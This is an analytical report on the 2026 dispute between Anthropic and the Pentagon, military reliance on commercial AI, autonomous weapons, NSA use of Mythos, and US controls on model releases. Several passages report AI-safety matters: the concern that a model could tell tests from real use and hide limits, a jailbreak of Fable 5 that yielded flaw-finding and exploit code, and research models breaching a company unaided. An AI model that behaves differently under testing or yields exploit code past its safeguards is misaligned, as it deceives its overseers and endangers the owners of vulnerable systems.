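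The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the court that the department couldn't be sure Anthropic would not train its red lines into a later version in a way that would emerge only in use. Lin found this unpersuasive because the department and outside cloud companies test every new Claude model before approving it, and Anthropic doesn't run or supervise those tests. But the tests are only partly reassuring, because a model from any supplier that can tell a test from real use might not show a hidden limit until an operation had begun.

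The Pentagon has tried to use a contract to reduce how often a model refuses requests. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes an expanded version of OpenAI's agreement, in which the Pentagon asks for a model with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept, a news site, obtained the agreement through a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

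It is unclear whether OpenAI ever agreed to this. The company says the document was a draft, that it rejected the wording and that the department removed it. The Pentagon also denies that the final contract contained the clause. But The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. OpenAI and the government had signed a separate document on 6 February, which indicates that OpenAI accepted the contents of a version with the same number. A government lawyer confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

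Even on OpenAI's account, the department proposed the clause and OpenAI got it removed. In that case a supplier successfully refused a military demand, though in private and over a clause the department was willing to give up. The clause also shows that the department regards a model's trained behaviour as something to negotiate. A low refusal rate might mean only that the model no longer refuses routine military work as if it were a crime, as with the public health agency, or it might mean that the model would help with almost anything. The published version is too heavily redacted to show which.

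### Withdrawing the model

Anthropic told the appeals court that it has no "kill switch" for a model in classified use, according to Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings*. Lin found the evidence for this undisputed. Once Anthropic hands a finished model to the department or one of its main contractors, it can't view requests to the model, alter it or shut it down. The model doesn't change by itself, so to update it Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department then tests and approves.

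The department's copy is therefore closer to published weights than to a hosted service, although only the government and its contractors can use it.

Anthropic can withhold the next version of its model. The majority in the appeals court thought this power was enough to create a risk, because the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The pace of progress supports this view. At the rate METR measured in November, the best new models after 180 days would manage software tasks about three times as long as the best models could at the start. A supplier that stops delivering new versions can't halt an operation, but it can leave a customer with an outdated model within a year.

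A supplier can limit military use this way only if the customer can't get a newer model from someone else and the supplier is free to leave. The government disputed that Anthropic was free to leave. It threatened to use the Defense Production Act, and Trump warned Anthropic of "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help during the phase-out. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, so nobody tested whether the government could have forced it to stay.

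### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

The four companies started with similar contracts in 2025, which covered uses from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". They diverged in 2026, when the Pentagon moved to put the models on its classified networks under Hegseth's "any lawful use" rule. Hegseth told Amodei in February that the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised Anthropic's concerns.

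OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer". In a message to employees that the press later obtained, Amodei called this "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the department of lying about what they had agreed. Amodei ran OpenAI's main rival and had just lost the department as a customer, so his description needs independent support. If the safety layer consists of filters that OpenAI operates, it could block prohibited uses, which Anthropic's contract terms couldn't do. If the department can switch it off, Amodei's description may be fair.

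Much less is known about Google and xAI. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of records on the four companies, many heavily redacted, but the only contract among them that covers deployment on a classified network is OpenAI's. In September The Intercept was still waiting for the other contracts. The January order makes it likely that Google and xAI accepted "any lawful use", but either might have obtained a private exception or a technical safeguard.

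Companies that accept the government's terms may gain another kind of influence. Biddle reports that the contracts call for developers to help shape how the armed forces use their technology. An engineer who works with a military team every week can warn that a model misreads certain images, and the team may listen, but this influence depends on the customer's goodwill. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies AI in warfare at Cambridge, instead sees engineers working in lockstep with the department on systems for surveillance and killing.

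### What NSPM-11 requires of suppliers

President Trump extended the demand for control to the intelligence agencies on 5 June, when he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It has three main consequences for suppliers:

- Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that their personnel depend on. A company also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.
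- Agencies must end their contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. This includes work as a subcontractor. An agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons such as operational need or testing, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days.
- Within 120 days, agencies had to revise their purchasing so that they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors.

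Claude Gov, as Lin describes it, already seems to meet the first requirement, since Anthropic can neither disable nor modify a deployed model. It is less clear whether the memorandum forbids a purely contractual limit. The memorandum never mentions such limits by name, and a term that a supplier cannot enforce doesn't obviously give the supplier the ability to prevent use. Outside readers have nonetheless taken the termination clause to cover contractual limits. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the clause as applying to companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. Breaking Defense interprets the clause the same way, and thinks the exceptions leave room for the National Security Agency (NSA) to keep using Claude Mythos. Hegseth's order in January makes the ambiguity largely irrelevant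 to new Pentagon contracts.

The memorandum also covers surveillance and autonomous weapons, the two subjects of Anthropic's limits. It prohibits unauthorised or unlawful surveillance, and it gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons, with a review every year after that. The Pentagon can loosen this directive without asking anyone outside the government, but it needed Anthropic's agreement to change the contract.

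### The best case for each side

The government's best argument is that it has to rely partly on a model's developer, and Anthropic was the only one of its developers that had told it some lawful missions were unacceptable. This argument doesn't depend on Anthropic acting with malice. Every advanced model is opaque, and its developer reshapes its behaviour with each version. The department can test a new version but can't be certain what it will do in situations nobody tested. The argument is a reasonable answer to Lin's point that Claude is technically no riskier than its rivals.

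Getting an exception to the limits could also take too long. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on 4 December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If so, an officer facing a swarm of incoming drones might have needed Anthropic's permission to let Claude direct the defences. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy, but even if such calls were rare, they could delay an urgent response.

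This argument justifies buying from another supplier, but it gives less support to the designation and still less to Trump's order that agencies with no military role stop using Claude. The majority's best reason for the designation was that contractors had also built Claude into military systems, so letting the department's own contract lapse would not remove it. Hegseth wanted a "clean break" instead of an inquiry into every contractor's use. But the government undermined its claim of danger by continuing to negotiate in March and discussing wider use of Mythos in April.

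Anthropic's best argument is that it knows how its product fails. A manufacturer that rates a crane for ten tonnes isn't claiming a veto over construction, and a developer that thinks its model can't yet choose targets reliably is giving similar advice. Katsas seemed to see the force of this in May, when he asked Swingle what was wrong with a restriction if the model wasn't reliable enough to decide which bombs to drop. She answered that the company was demanding an "operational veto". Anthropic had also disclosed both limits from the start, and the department had worked under them for two years without identifying a supply-chain risk.

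The comparison with a crane suits weapons better than surveillance. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a question of reliability, but its main objection to surveillance was that the law had not kept up with the technology. Many people would agree, but that is a policy judgment, and Anthropic is no better placed than Congress to make it. The company can still decline to take part, as any firm may decline work it considers wrong. It has a weaker claim to decide what the government may do with a model after buying it.

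### What the refusal changed

The public dates show the Pentagon signing up replacements quickly and taking longer to put them to use.

| Date in 2026 | Step towards replacing Claude |
|---|---|
| 6 February | OpenAI and the government sign a document expanding their 2025 contract |
| 27 February | Trump and Hegseth order a six-month phase-out of Claude; OpenAI announces its new deal within hours |
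| Early March | The Pentagon gives its offices 180 days to remove Claude |
| May | The Pentagon announces agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks |
| 8 June | The Pentagon is still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements |
| Early September | The 180 days expire |

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* reports the May agreements, and Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports the June tests. Most of these dates are for signings and tests, so they don't show when another model took over each of Claude's tasks.

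The refusal doesn't seem to have denied the military any capability. Claude remained available during the phase-out, and Anthropic could not switch it off. The department had a second supplier on the day of the break and eight agreements by May.

The department was still testing replacements 101 days after the break, so replacing a model in classified systems evidently takes months. Contractors also had to rework products built on Claude. But most of this delay resulted from the government's decision to remove Claude everywhere. If it had kept Claude for permitted work and used a rival's model for the rest, it would have had much less to replace.

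The main effect was to move work to Anthropic's rivals. Nobody has shown that this work included mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon asked only for lawful uses. Anthropic's limits no longer constrain either use, at least under the Pentagon's new contracts, because the Pentagon uses a rival's model instead.

The government was most lenient where Claude was hardest to replace. The NSA, part of the Defense Department, reportedly began using Mythos in April, when no other company had a model as good at developing attacks. It was still using Mythos in June, according to Breaking Defense. Anthropic therefore had some bargaining power over its most advanced model, though there is no public evidence that it used this power to get its two limits accepted.

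Refusing was expensive, but Anthropic could afford it. The company told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cost it at least half of its revenue from defence-related clients and billions of dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers told it they were worried about the designation. Lin's injunction prevented much of this damage, and in November investors put $81 billion into the company. A smaller supplier that depended on defence contracts might not have survived long enough to win in court, which would give its managers a reason not to refuse.

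A joint refusal by all the leading developers would have been harder to get round. The idea has some support among their staff. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief in Anthropic's favour from employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity. Their employers still signed up with the Pentagon. Even if they had refused, NSPM-11 lets agencies adapt open-source models or develop their own. If open-weight models are no further behind at other military tasks than at hacking, a joint refusal could have delayed the Pentagon by only a few months, and not at all on tasks that an older model already does well enough.

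## Whether military programmes lead or follow commercial AI

The Pentagon could replace Anthropic because other companies had already built similar models for their ordinary customers. That seems typical of general-purpose models, so armed forces that buy them are mostly buying dangerous capabilities that would have emerged anyway. This is less true of capabilities that few civilians would pay for, such as weapons that choose their own targets.

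### What the Pentagon pays for general models

When the Pentagon announced four contracts of up to $200 million in July 2025, its chief AI officer spoke of "leveraging commercially available solutions" (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The companies were to adapt their existing models for military work so that the models could carry out a series of steps on their own.

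For most of the four companies, the contracts were small relative to revenue. Anthropic said its annualised revenue had passed $5 billion in August 2025, so the full $200 million, if paid within a year, would have added about 4%. By the end of June 2026 its revenue was on track for $50 billion a year, or about $200 million every day and a half, according to *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026). Alphabet, which owns Google, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so its contract was less than 0.1% of a year's sales.

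The $200 million contract could have mattered more to xAI because the company's revenue was small, but it would have covered less than a week of xAI's spending. Bloomberg reported in June 2025 that xAI expected revenue of about $500 million that year and was spending about $1 billion a month, most of it from investors.

These figures leave out classified contracts and sales through intermediaries such as Palantir, so they understate military demand. The true total would have to be many times larger to rival commercial demand as a reason to train better models.

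Governments also pay for the chips that run the models. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times story, describes a secret request for $9 billion. Congress had not yet approved it in May. The request is less than a tenth of Anthropic's $100 billion computing commitment. The agencies wanted the chips mainly to use the latest commercial models on their own networks.

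### When the models reached military users

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give AI models to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It started with Google's Gemini. The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three are approved there for sensitive but unclassified work.

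| Model | First public release | First broad or known military access | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | GenAI.mil, August 2026 | 45 months |
| Claude | March 2023 | Defence and intelligence agencies, 2024 | 1 to 2 years |
| Grok | November 2023 | GenAI.mil, August 2026 | 33 months |
| Gemini | December 2023 | GenAI.mil, December 2025 | 24 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | None | NSA, by April 2026 | Military first |

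The table exaggerates the lag because it gives dates for products, not for their versions. An officer who opened ChatGPT on GenAI.mil in August 2026 got a much better model than the public had in 2022. Some parts of the armed forces had also been using other AI tools for a year or more. But the military version started with fewer features than the commercial one, and the Pentagon planned to add more over time.

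Much of the delay came from procedure. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, mentions months of security testing before the approval. On classified networks, the CIA and the NSA also lacked hardware. The newest versions of ChatGPT needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which require a lot of power and liquid cooling, and the agencies had not set aside enough money for suitable buildings. In May 2026 this was preventing them from testing or using those versions on their classified networks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Classified data centres are physically separate from commercial ones, so a cloud company can't simply reassign its existing chips.

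NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, tells agencies to close the gap between publicly available models and those available for national security work. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls this a tacit admission that classification and procurement had left the armed forces behind. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief responsible AI officer, wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that the government is a customer for a technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from".

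U.S. Cyber Command, which runs military hacking operations, also acts as a customer for commercial AI. In 2026 it received its first dedicated funding for AI programmes, which it is using to test commercial models and build systems that can switch between them. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, told Axios that operators might even want an open-source Chinese model (*How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*, 2026).

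Agencies that didn't have the chips to run the newest ChatGPT probably could not have trained a rival to it, since training a model needs far more computing power than running one. A secret military model could still be ahead of all commercial products, and a secret program built for one narrow task is much harder to rule out than a general-purpose model.

### The NSA and Mythos

The best evidence against a general military lag is the NSA's reported use of Mythos Preview. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported this on 19 April, citing two sources, one of whom said that other parts of the Defense Department were using the model too. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026). But in May, officials told the New York Times that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had authorised the NSA to keep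 using an advanced Anthropic model despite the Pentagon's designation.

So at least one military agency was ahead of nearly everyone in hacking, though it had not produced the model. Its lead was not secure. In June the administration restricted exports of Anthropic's newest models, and Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that some NSA analysts then lost access to Mythos 5. An official said that the agency's red teams, which test its own defences by attacking them, had been getting Mythos through Project Glasswing. The NSA may have kept earlier versions under other arrangements.

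The same story reports that Senator Mark Warner, citing the NSA's director, had said Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. A US official later said that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was a test of internal networks. A red team often starts with access that a foreign attacker would not have, so his remark is weak evidence of how easily an outsider could get in.

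If the Financial Times is right, the NSA's use of Mythos wasn't only defensive. The newspaper's report on Anthropic's engineers at the agency mentioned networks in China and Iran as possible targets. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* notes that nobody has established whether the engineers took part in live operations. *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) says they were also building custom applications. A model adapted this way might do things that no commercial customer can make it do. The military would then have contributed to a dangerous capability, though only modestly if the model already had most of the skill when the NSA received it.

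Anthropic seems to have got better terms in return. The contract it was finalising with the NSA in May left out the phrase "any lawful use" and excluded Americans' data. These terms come close to one of the two limits the Pentagon had refused. Officials said the spy agencies could easily accept them because the law already restricts what they may collect about Americans.

The NSA wants early access to AI models to become normal. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency has a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme, and Executive Order 14409 provides for early government access. A few specialists could therefore get new models without the usual lag, while most of the 3 million potential users of GenAI.mil keep waiting for approved versions.

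### Autonomous weapons and drone swarms

Weapons that attack without a human choosing each target are older than modern AI. Israel's Harpy, a drone from around 1990, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it. The Harpy does not have to interpret images or language, because it detects the radar's transmissions. Recognising a truck under trees, or telling a soldier from a farmer, is much harder, and the software for this draws on decades of mostly civilian research into computer vision.

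Military funding could still determine how soon the pieces become a working weapon. For the 2027 fiscal year, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which develops and tests drones and the software that coordinates them. The group received $225.9 million the year before. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes this as possibly the largest one-year increase for any defence programme, and gives the total request for drones and counter-drone technology as $75 billion. DAWG's request was 68 times the combined ceiling of the four AI contracts of 2025.

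Most of that money will probably not arrive. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that only $1 billion was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on a reconciliation bill, a kind of budget law that can pass the Senate with a simple majority. None of the spending bills in Congress included the reconciliation money, according to Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (2026). In September the group's director said he didn't know whether the money would come. Beinart's *Coons* (2026) reports that on 23 November the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel said Congress was out of time for reconciliation.

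Even $1 billion would be more than four times what DAWG had in 2026, and other money may follow. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $92 billion more than the administration's regular discretionary request, for areas including drones. *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in June that the department would cut conventional weapons to protect its drone plans if reconciliation failed. But Congress hasn't provided the $54.6 billion, so that figure doesn't measure current military spending on autonomy.

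A large budget also does not show that the technology works. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, refers to a series of test failures that the Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025. A commentary in Defense One (2026) adds that the US armed forces have historically bought technology more slowly than it changes and have no established doctrine for fighting with swarms, which are groups of drones that share information and divide up tasks so that one person can direct many of them.

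Hegseth gave a similar reason for proposing a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, saying that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). The command should reach its first operational stage by 1 October 2027, according to a memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Its mission includes integrating the armed forces with industry. DAWG's staff also work with companies, testing their systems and giving them live feedback, according to Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller.

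Private firms also build much of this technology, but unlike with chatbots, the Pentagon decides what they build. If it stopped buying, delivery companies would still want drones that avoid trees, but hardly anyone would pay for a drone that can find and hit a moving tank despite jamming.

### The Pentagon's rules on autonomy

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last revised in 2023, allows autonomous weapons but requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve certain weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, before development and again before use.

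The update that NSPM-11 ordered was due by 3 September 2026. Michael Horowitz, who worked on these questions at the Pentagon under President Biden, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the update was already expected and made sense given how fast the technology was changing, but that everything depended on its content. According to Small Wars Journal, the update might relax the rules for lower-risk systems and keep a human decision for lethal ones. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) identifies a more basic problem: people can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

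Some senators want firmer limits. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes a Senate warning that the Pentagon is combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). A Senate committee has approved such rules (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), but they will take effect only if the final law includes them.

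Rules of this kind mainly affect how systems are used. A drone that can follow a vehicle its operator has marked already contains most of the software it would need to select a vehicle without the operator. Whether it waits for the operator may depend on a setting, which a government can change quickly if it is losing a war.

### What autonomy has achieved in Ukraine

Ukraine is the clearest example of how pressure affects that decision. Both sides use huge numbers of small attack drones that pilots steer by live video. The drones' weak point is their radio link, which jamming can break. Even without jamming, the link often fails in the last few hundred metres, when the drone drops low and hills or buildings block the signal.

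Watling and Reynolds (2025), of the British defence institute RUSI, report in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War* that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the pilot's skill. Most of those that hit an armoured vehicle failed to destroy it. Small drones still accounted for 60% to 70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment because Ukraine used so many.

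Autonomy helps drones with the final approach. The pilot locks on to a target, and a small computer on the drone then tracks it in the video and steers, even if the link to the pilot is lost. Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit would need on average between six and seven drones per hit without autonomous navigation and between one and two with it.

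That gain is large enough to explain why armies want autonomy, whatever they think about letting machines kill. But the figures are less reliable than they look, because they come from people involved in Ukraine's drone effort rather than from a controlled trial, and units may save their better drones and pilots for missions likely to succeed. A target lock can also fail in smoke or when a vehicle drives behind a house.

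Bondar did not find fully autonomous weapons in regular use. A person still chose the target, and the machine took over a task that a person could no longer do. Both armies also avoided jamming without AI by flying drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable for many kilometres. The cable limits range and can snag, but it keeps a human in control until impact. Under pressure, both armies adopted whatever worked, whether or not it involved autonomy.

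Ukraine's developers mostly used small vision models that run on cheap chips, so they did not need a leading AI company's permission or its newest model. Limits on access to frontier models would have done almost nothing to slow their work, which depended on a wartime buyer, quick feedback from the front and components that anyone could order.

### Offensive hacking

States led in hacking long before language models existed. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that they have long been able to find or buy zero-days, flaws that attackers can exploit before a patch exists, to use against well-defended targets. China has a system that passes newly discovered flaws to the state, which can report them to developers or keep them for attacks.

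Military research also led in automating the work. In 2016 DARPA held its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which purpose-built programs attacked one another and repaired their own flaws without human help. But they worked in a simplified environment made for the contest, and they could not have followed a plain-English instruction to break into a browser.

Commercial general-purpose models then overtook this line of work. The NSA's interest in Mythos suggests that the agency had no model of the same quality. If it had, it would have had less reason to seek an exception from its own department's ban, although it might still have wanted a second tool. Chinese operators also seem to use what is on the market. Risky Bulletin's *White House lets private companies carry out offensive cyber ops* (2026) reports that suspected Chinese hackers breached Taiwanese government networks with publicly available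 AI tools. Sutton (2026), the Pentagon's senior official for cyber policy, told a House committee in April that China would use AI and its command over its technology sector to carry out such operations faster and on a larger scale.

Critics of military demand have a better case about the future. In August, as the title of the same bulletin indicates, the White House allowed private companies to carry out offensive operations, which could create new lawful customers for hacking tools. *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a planned strategy that emphasises offensive operations, AI and closer ties with industry. If developers start training models specifically for attack because these buyers pay for it, military demand will be speeding up the capability itself. However, Novotny told Axios that Cyber Command would never release a tool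 with no human in the loop.

### Maven and the war with Iran

Maven shows how a military can follow commercial AI in developing components but lead in combining them. The Pentagon started the project in 2017 to identify objects in drone video. Google helped, but declined to renew its contract after staff protests. Palantir's later version combines satellite images, video and other intelligence on one map, flags possible targets, and helps staff match each target with a weapon and seek approval from their superiors.

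The main gain is in labour. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps estimated from exercises that about 20 people using Maven could match the output of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The estimate did not measure how often targets were wrong.

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 tested the system at full scale. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. This average does not measure how long a person spent on each target, because many teams worked in parallel and staff may have prepared much of the list before the war.

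One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports, citing US officials, attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports Palantir's statement that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be partly true. If an old record still listed the building as military, the software may have worked as designed while the speed of the campaign left too little time for anyone to check the record. Investigators would need to know when the school was added to the target list, what warnings existed and who saw them.

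Claude's role is even less clear. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) states that the military had licensed Anthropic's models in the Iran operation, which began the day after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using them. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. A language model in such a system might summarise reports, answer an analyst's questions or help to rank targets, and these uses carry very different risks. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted in May that the Pentagon had not explained how it used AI to find targets in Iran. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike.

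The Pentagon put a commercial language model into targeting software that it had been funding since long before such models were useful. The dangerous capability, choosing targets so quickly that people may be unable to check them, came from combining the two and did not require a model built for war.

### China's armed forces

China's military also relies on civilian AI, and it can adopt open-weight models without negotiating with their developers. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) examined 2,857 AI-related contract notices that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and their institutes remained important suppliers, but many contracts went to younger private companies and civilian universities. Published notices exclude the most secret work, so the study is better evidence of who supplies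 ordinary military AI than of what the most advanced systems can do.

Reuters' *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (2025) searched Chinese tenders, patents and research papers for particular models. A dozen military tenders from 2025 referred to DeepSeek, and only one to Alibaba's Qwen. In February 2025, the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek, a month after DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model. That lag appears far shorter than the years it took to bring ChatGPT to GenAI.mil.

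The comparison makes Norinco look more advanced than it may be, since a vehicle shown at a launch event may be far from service with troops. A tender records what a buyer wants, and a patent doesn't prove that anyone has built the invention. There is very little public evidence of how well any of these systems perform, and China's armed forces have not fought a war in which outsiders could watch them.

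American models may also be contributing to Chinese military AI. According to a report carried by C4ISRNet in July 2026, Chinese military researchers used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train defence systems. If so, a company's refusal to sell to a military does not prevent that military from using the company's models to develop its own systems.

### Where each capability first appeared

The public record supports the following attributions. Secret programmes could change some of them, most likely those for hacking.

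| Dangerous capability | Sector where it first appeared | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking by purpose-built automatic programs | Military-funded research | DARPA's contest in 2016, in a simplified environment |
| Finding and exploiting flaws with a general model | Commercial | Mythos Preview's skill grew out of general programming ability, and the NSA got the model from Anthropic |
| Breaking into a real company with no human directing the attack | Commercial, before release | OpenAI's research models entered Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 |
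| Helping novices to make biological weapons | Commercial, if it exists | Anthropic could not rule it out for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025; no earlier military model is known |
| Attacking without a human choosing each target | Military | Harpy, from around 1990, but only against radars |
| Steering to a chosen target after losing the radio link, on cheap drones | Private firms working for a wartime military | Higher reported hit rates in Ukraine, without controlled trials |
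| Proposing targets faster than people can easily check them | Military, with commercial components | Maven's use in Iran; its part in the Minab strike remains disputed |
| Coordinated attack by a large swarm | Not yet shown to work reliably | Large US budget requests, but also failed tests and no established doctrine |

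## What US government controls on releases and chips have done

The administration let the NSA use Mythos, but it tried several times in 2026 to limit who else could use similar models. It kept two of the strongest American models from the public, one for 18 days and the other for 13, but there is no public evidence that this delayed the training of any model. Chip export controls can delay training, but only abroad, and the newest took effect on 19 November.

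| Date in 2026 | What the government did | Legal basis | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late April | Opposed access to Mythos Preview for about 70 more organisations | None given | Five or six weeks at most |
| 2 June | Set up a voluntary review in Executive Order 14409 | The president's authority over federal agencies | Up to 30 days for companies that take part |
| 12 June | Ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Unpublished, probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | 18 days |
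| 25 June | Asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 | None, since it was a request | 13 days |
| September | Asked developers not to give British testers new models before release | None, since it was a request | None known to releases |

### The April objection

In late April, officials told Anthropic that they opposed its plan to add about 70 organisations to the 50 or so that already had Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that officials feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own work with the model.

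The fear of misuse was reasonable, since unauthorised people had got into the model on the day Anthropic announced it. But the concern about computing power was a large customer's worry about its own priority for access, not a security reason for a bank or a software company to go without the model.

Officials cited no law, but Anthropic did not announce an expansion until 2 June. It then added about 150 organisations, more than twice as many as in the plan officials had opposed. There is no public explanation of what changed. Anthropic may have found more computing power, or its security requirements for new members may have satisfied the White House.

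### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the same day. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a review with three parts:

1. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of hacking ability.
2. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
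3. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

The 30 days come before the first vetted outsiders get the model, so the public could wait much longer. The order doesn't stop the developer from using the model for its own research during the review, so even a company that cooperates fully can keep developing the next model at its usual pace.

The order defines a covered model only by its hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out two other possible gaps: a major developer might decline to take part, or the government might need more than 30 days to find the risks. It also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about leading models would attract attackers.

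Another part of the order may matter more to defenders. It requires agencies to create a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Agencies must also help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Glasswing's results suggest defenders need this kind of help most. But the Treasury, which leads the clearinghouse, had not specifically requested 2027 funding for it, according to the Congressional Research Service.

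### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

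The government did not publish the order. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the order's most likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activities that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has regularly used this power to send chip companies letters about particular customers in China, but it had never before applied it to every foreigner in the world.

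Amazon researchers triggered the export controls by reporting that they had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Baran (2026) adds in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that NSA reviewers had also raised concerns.

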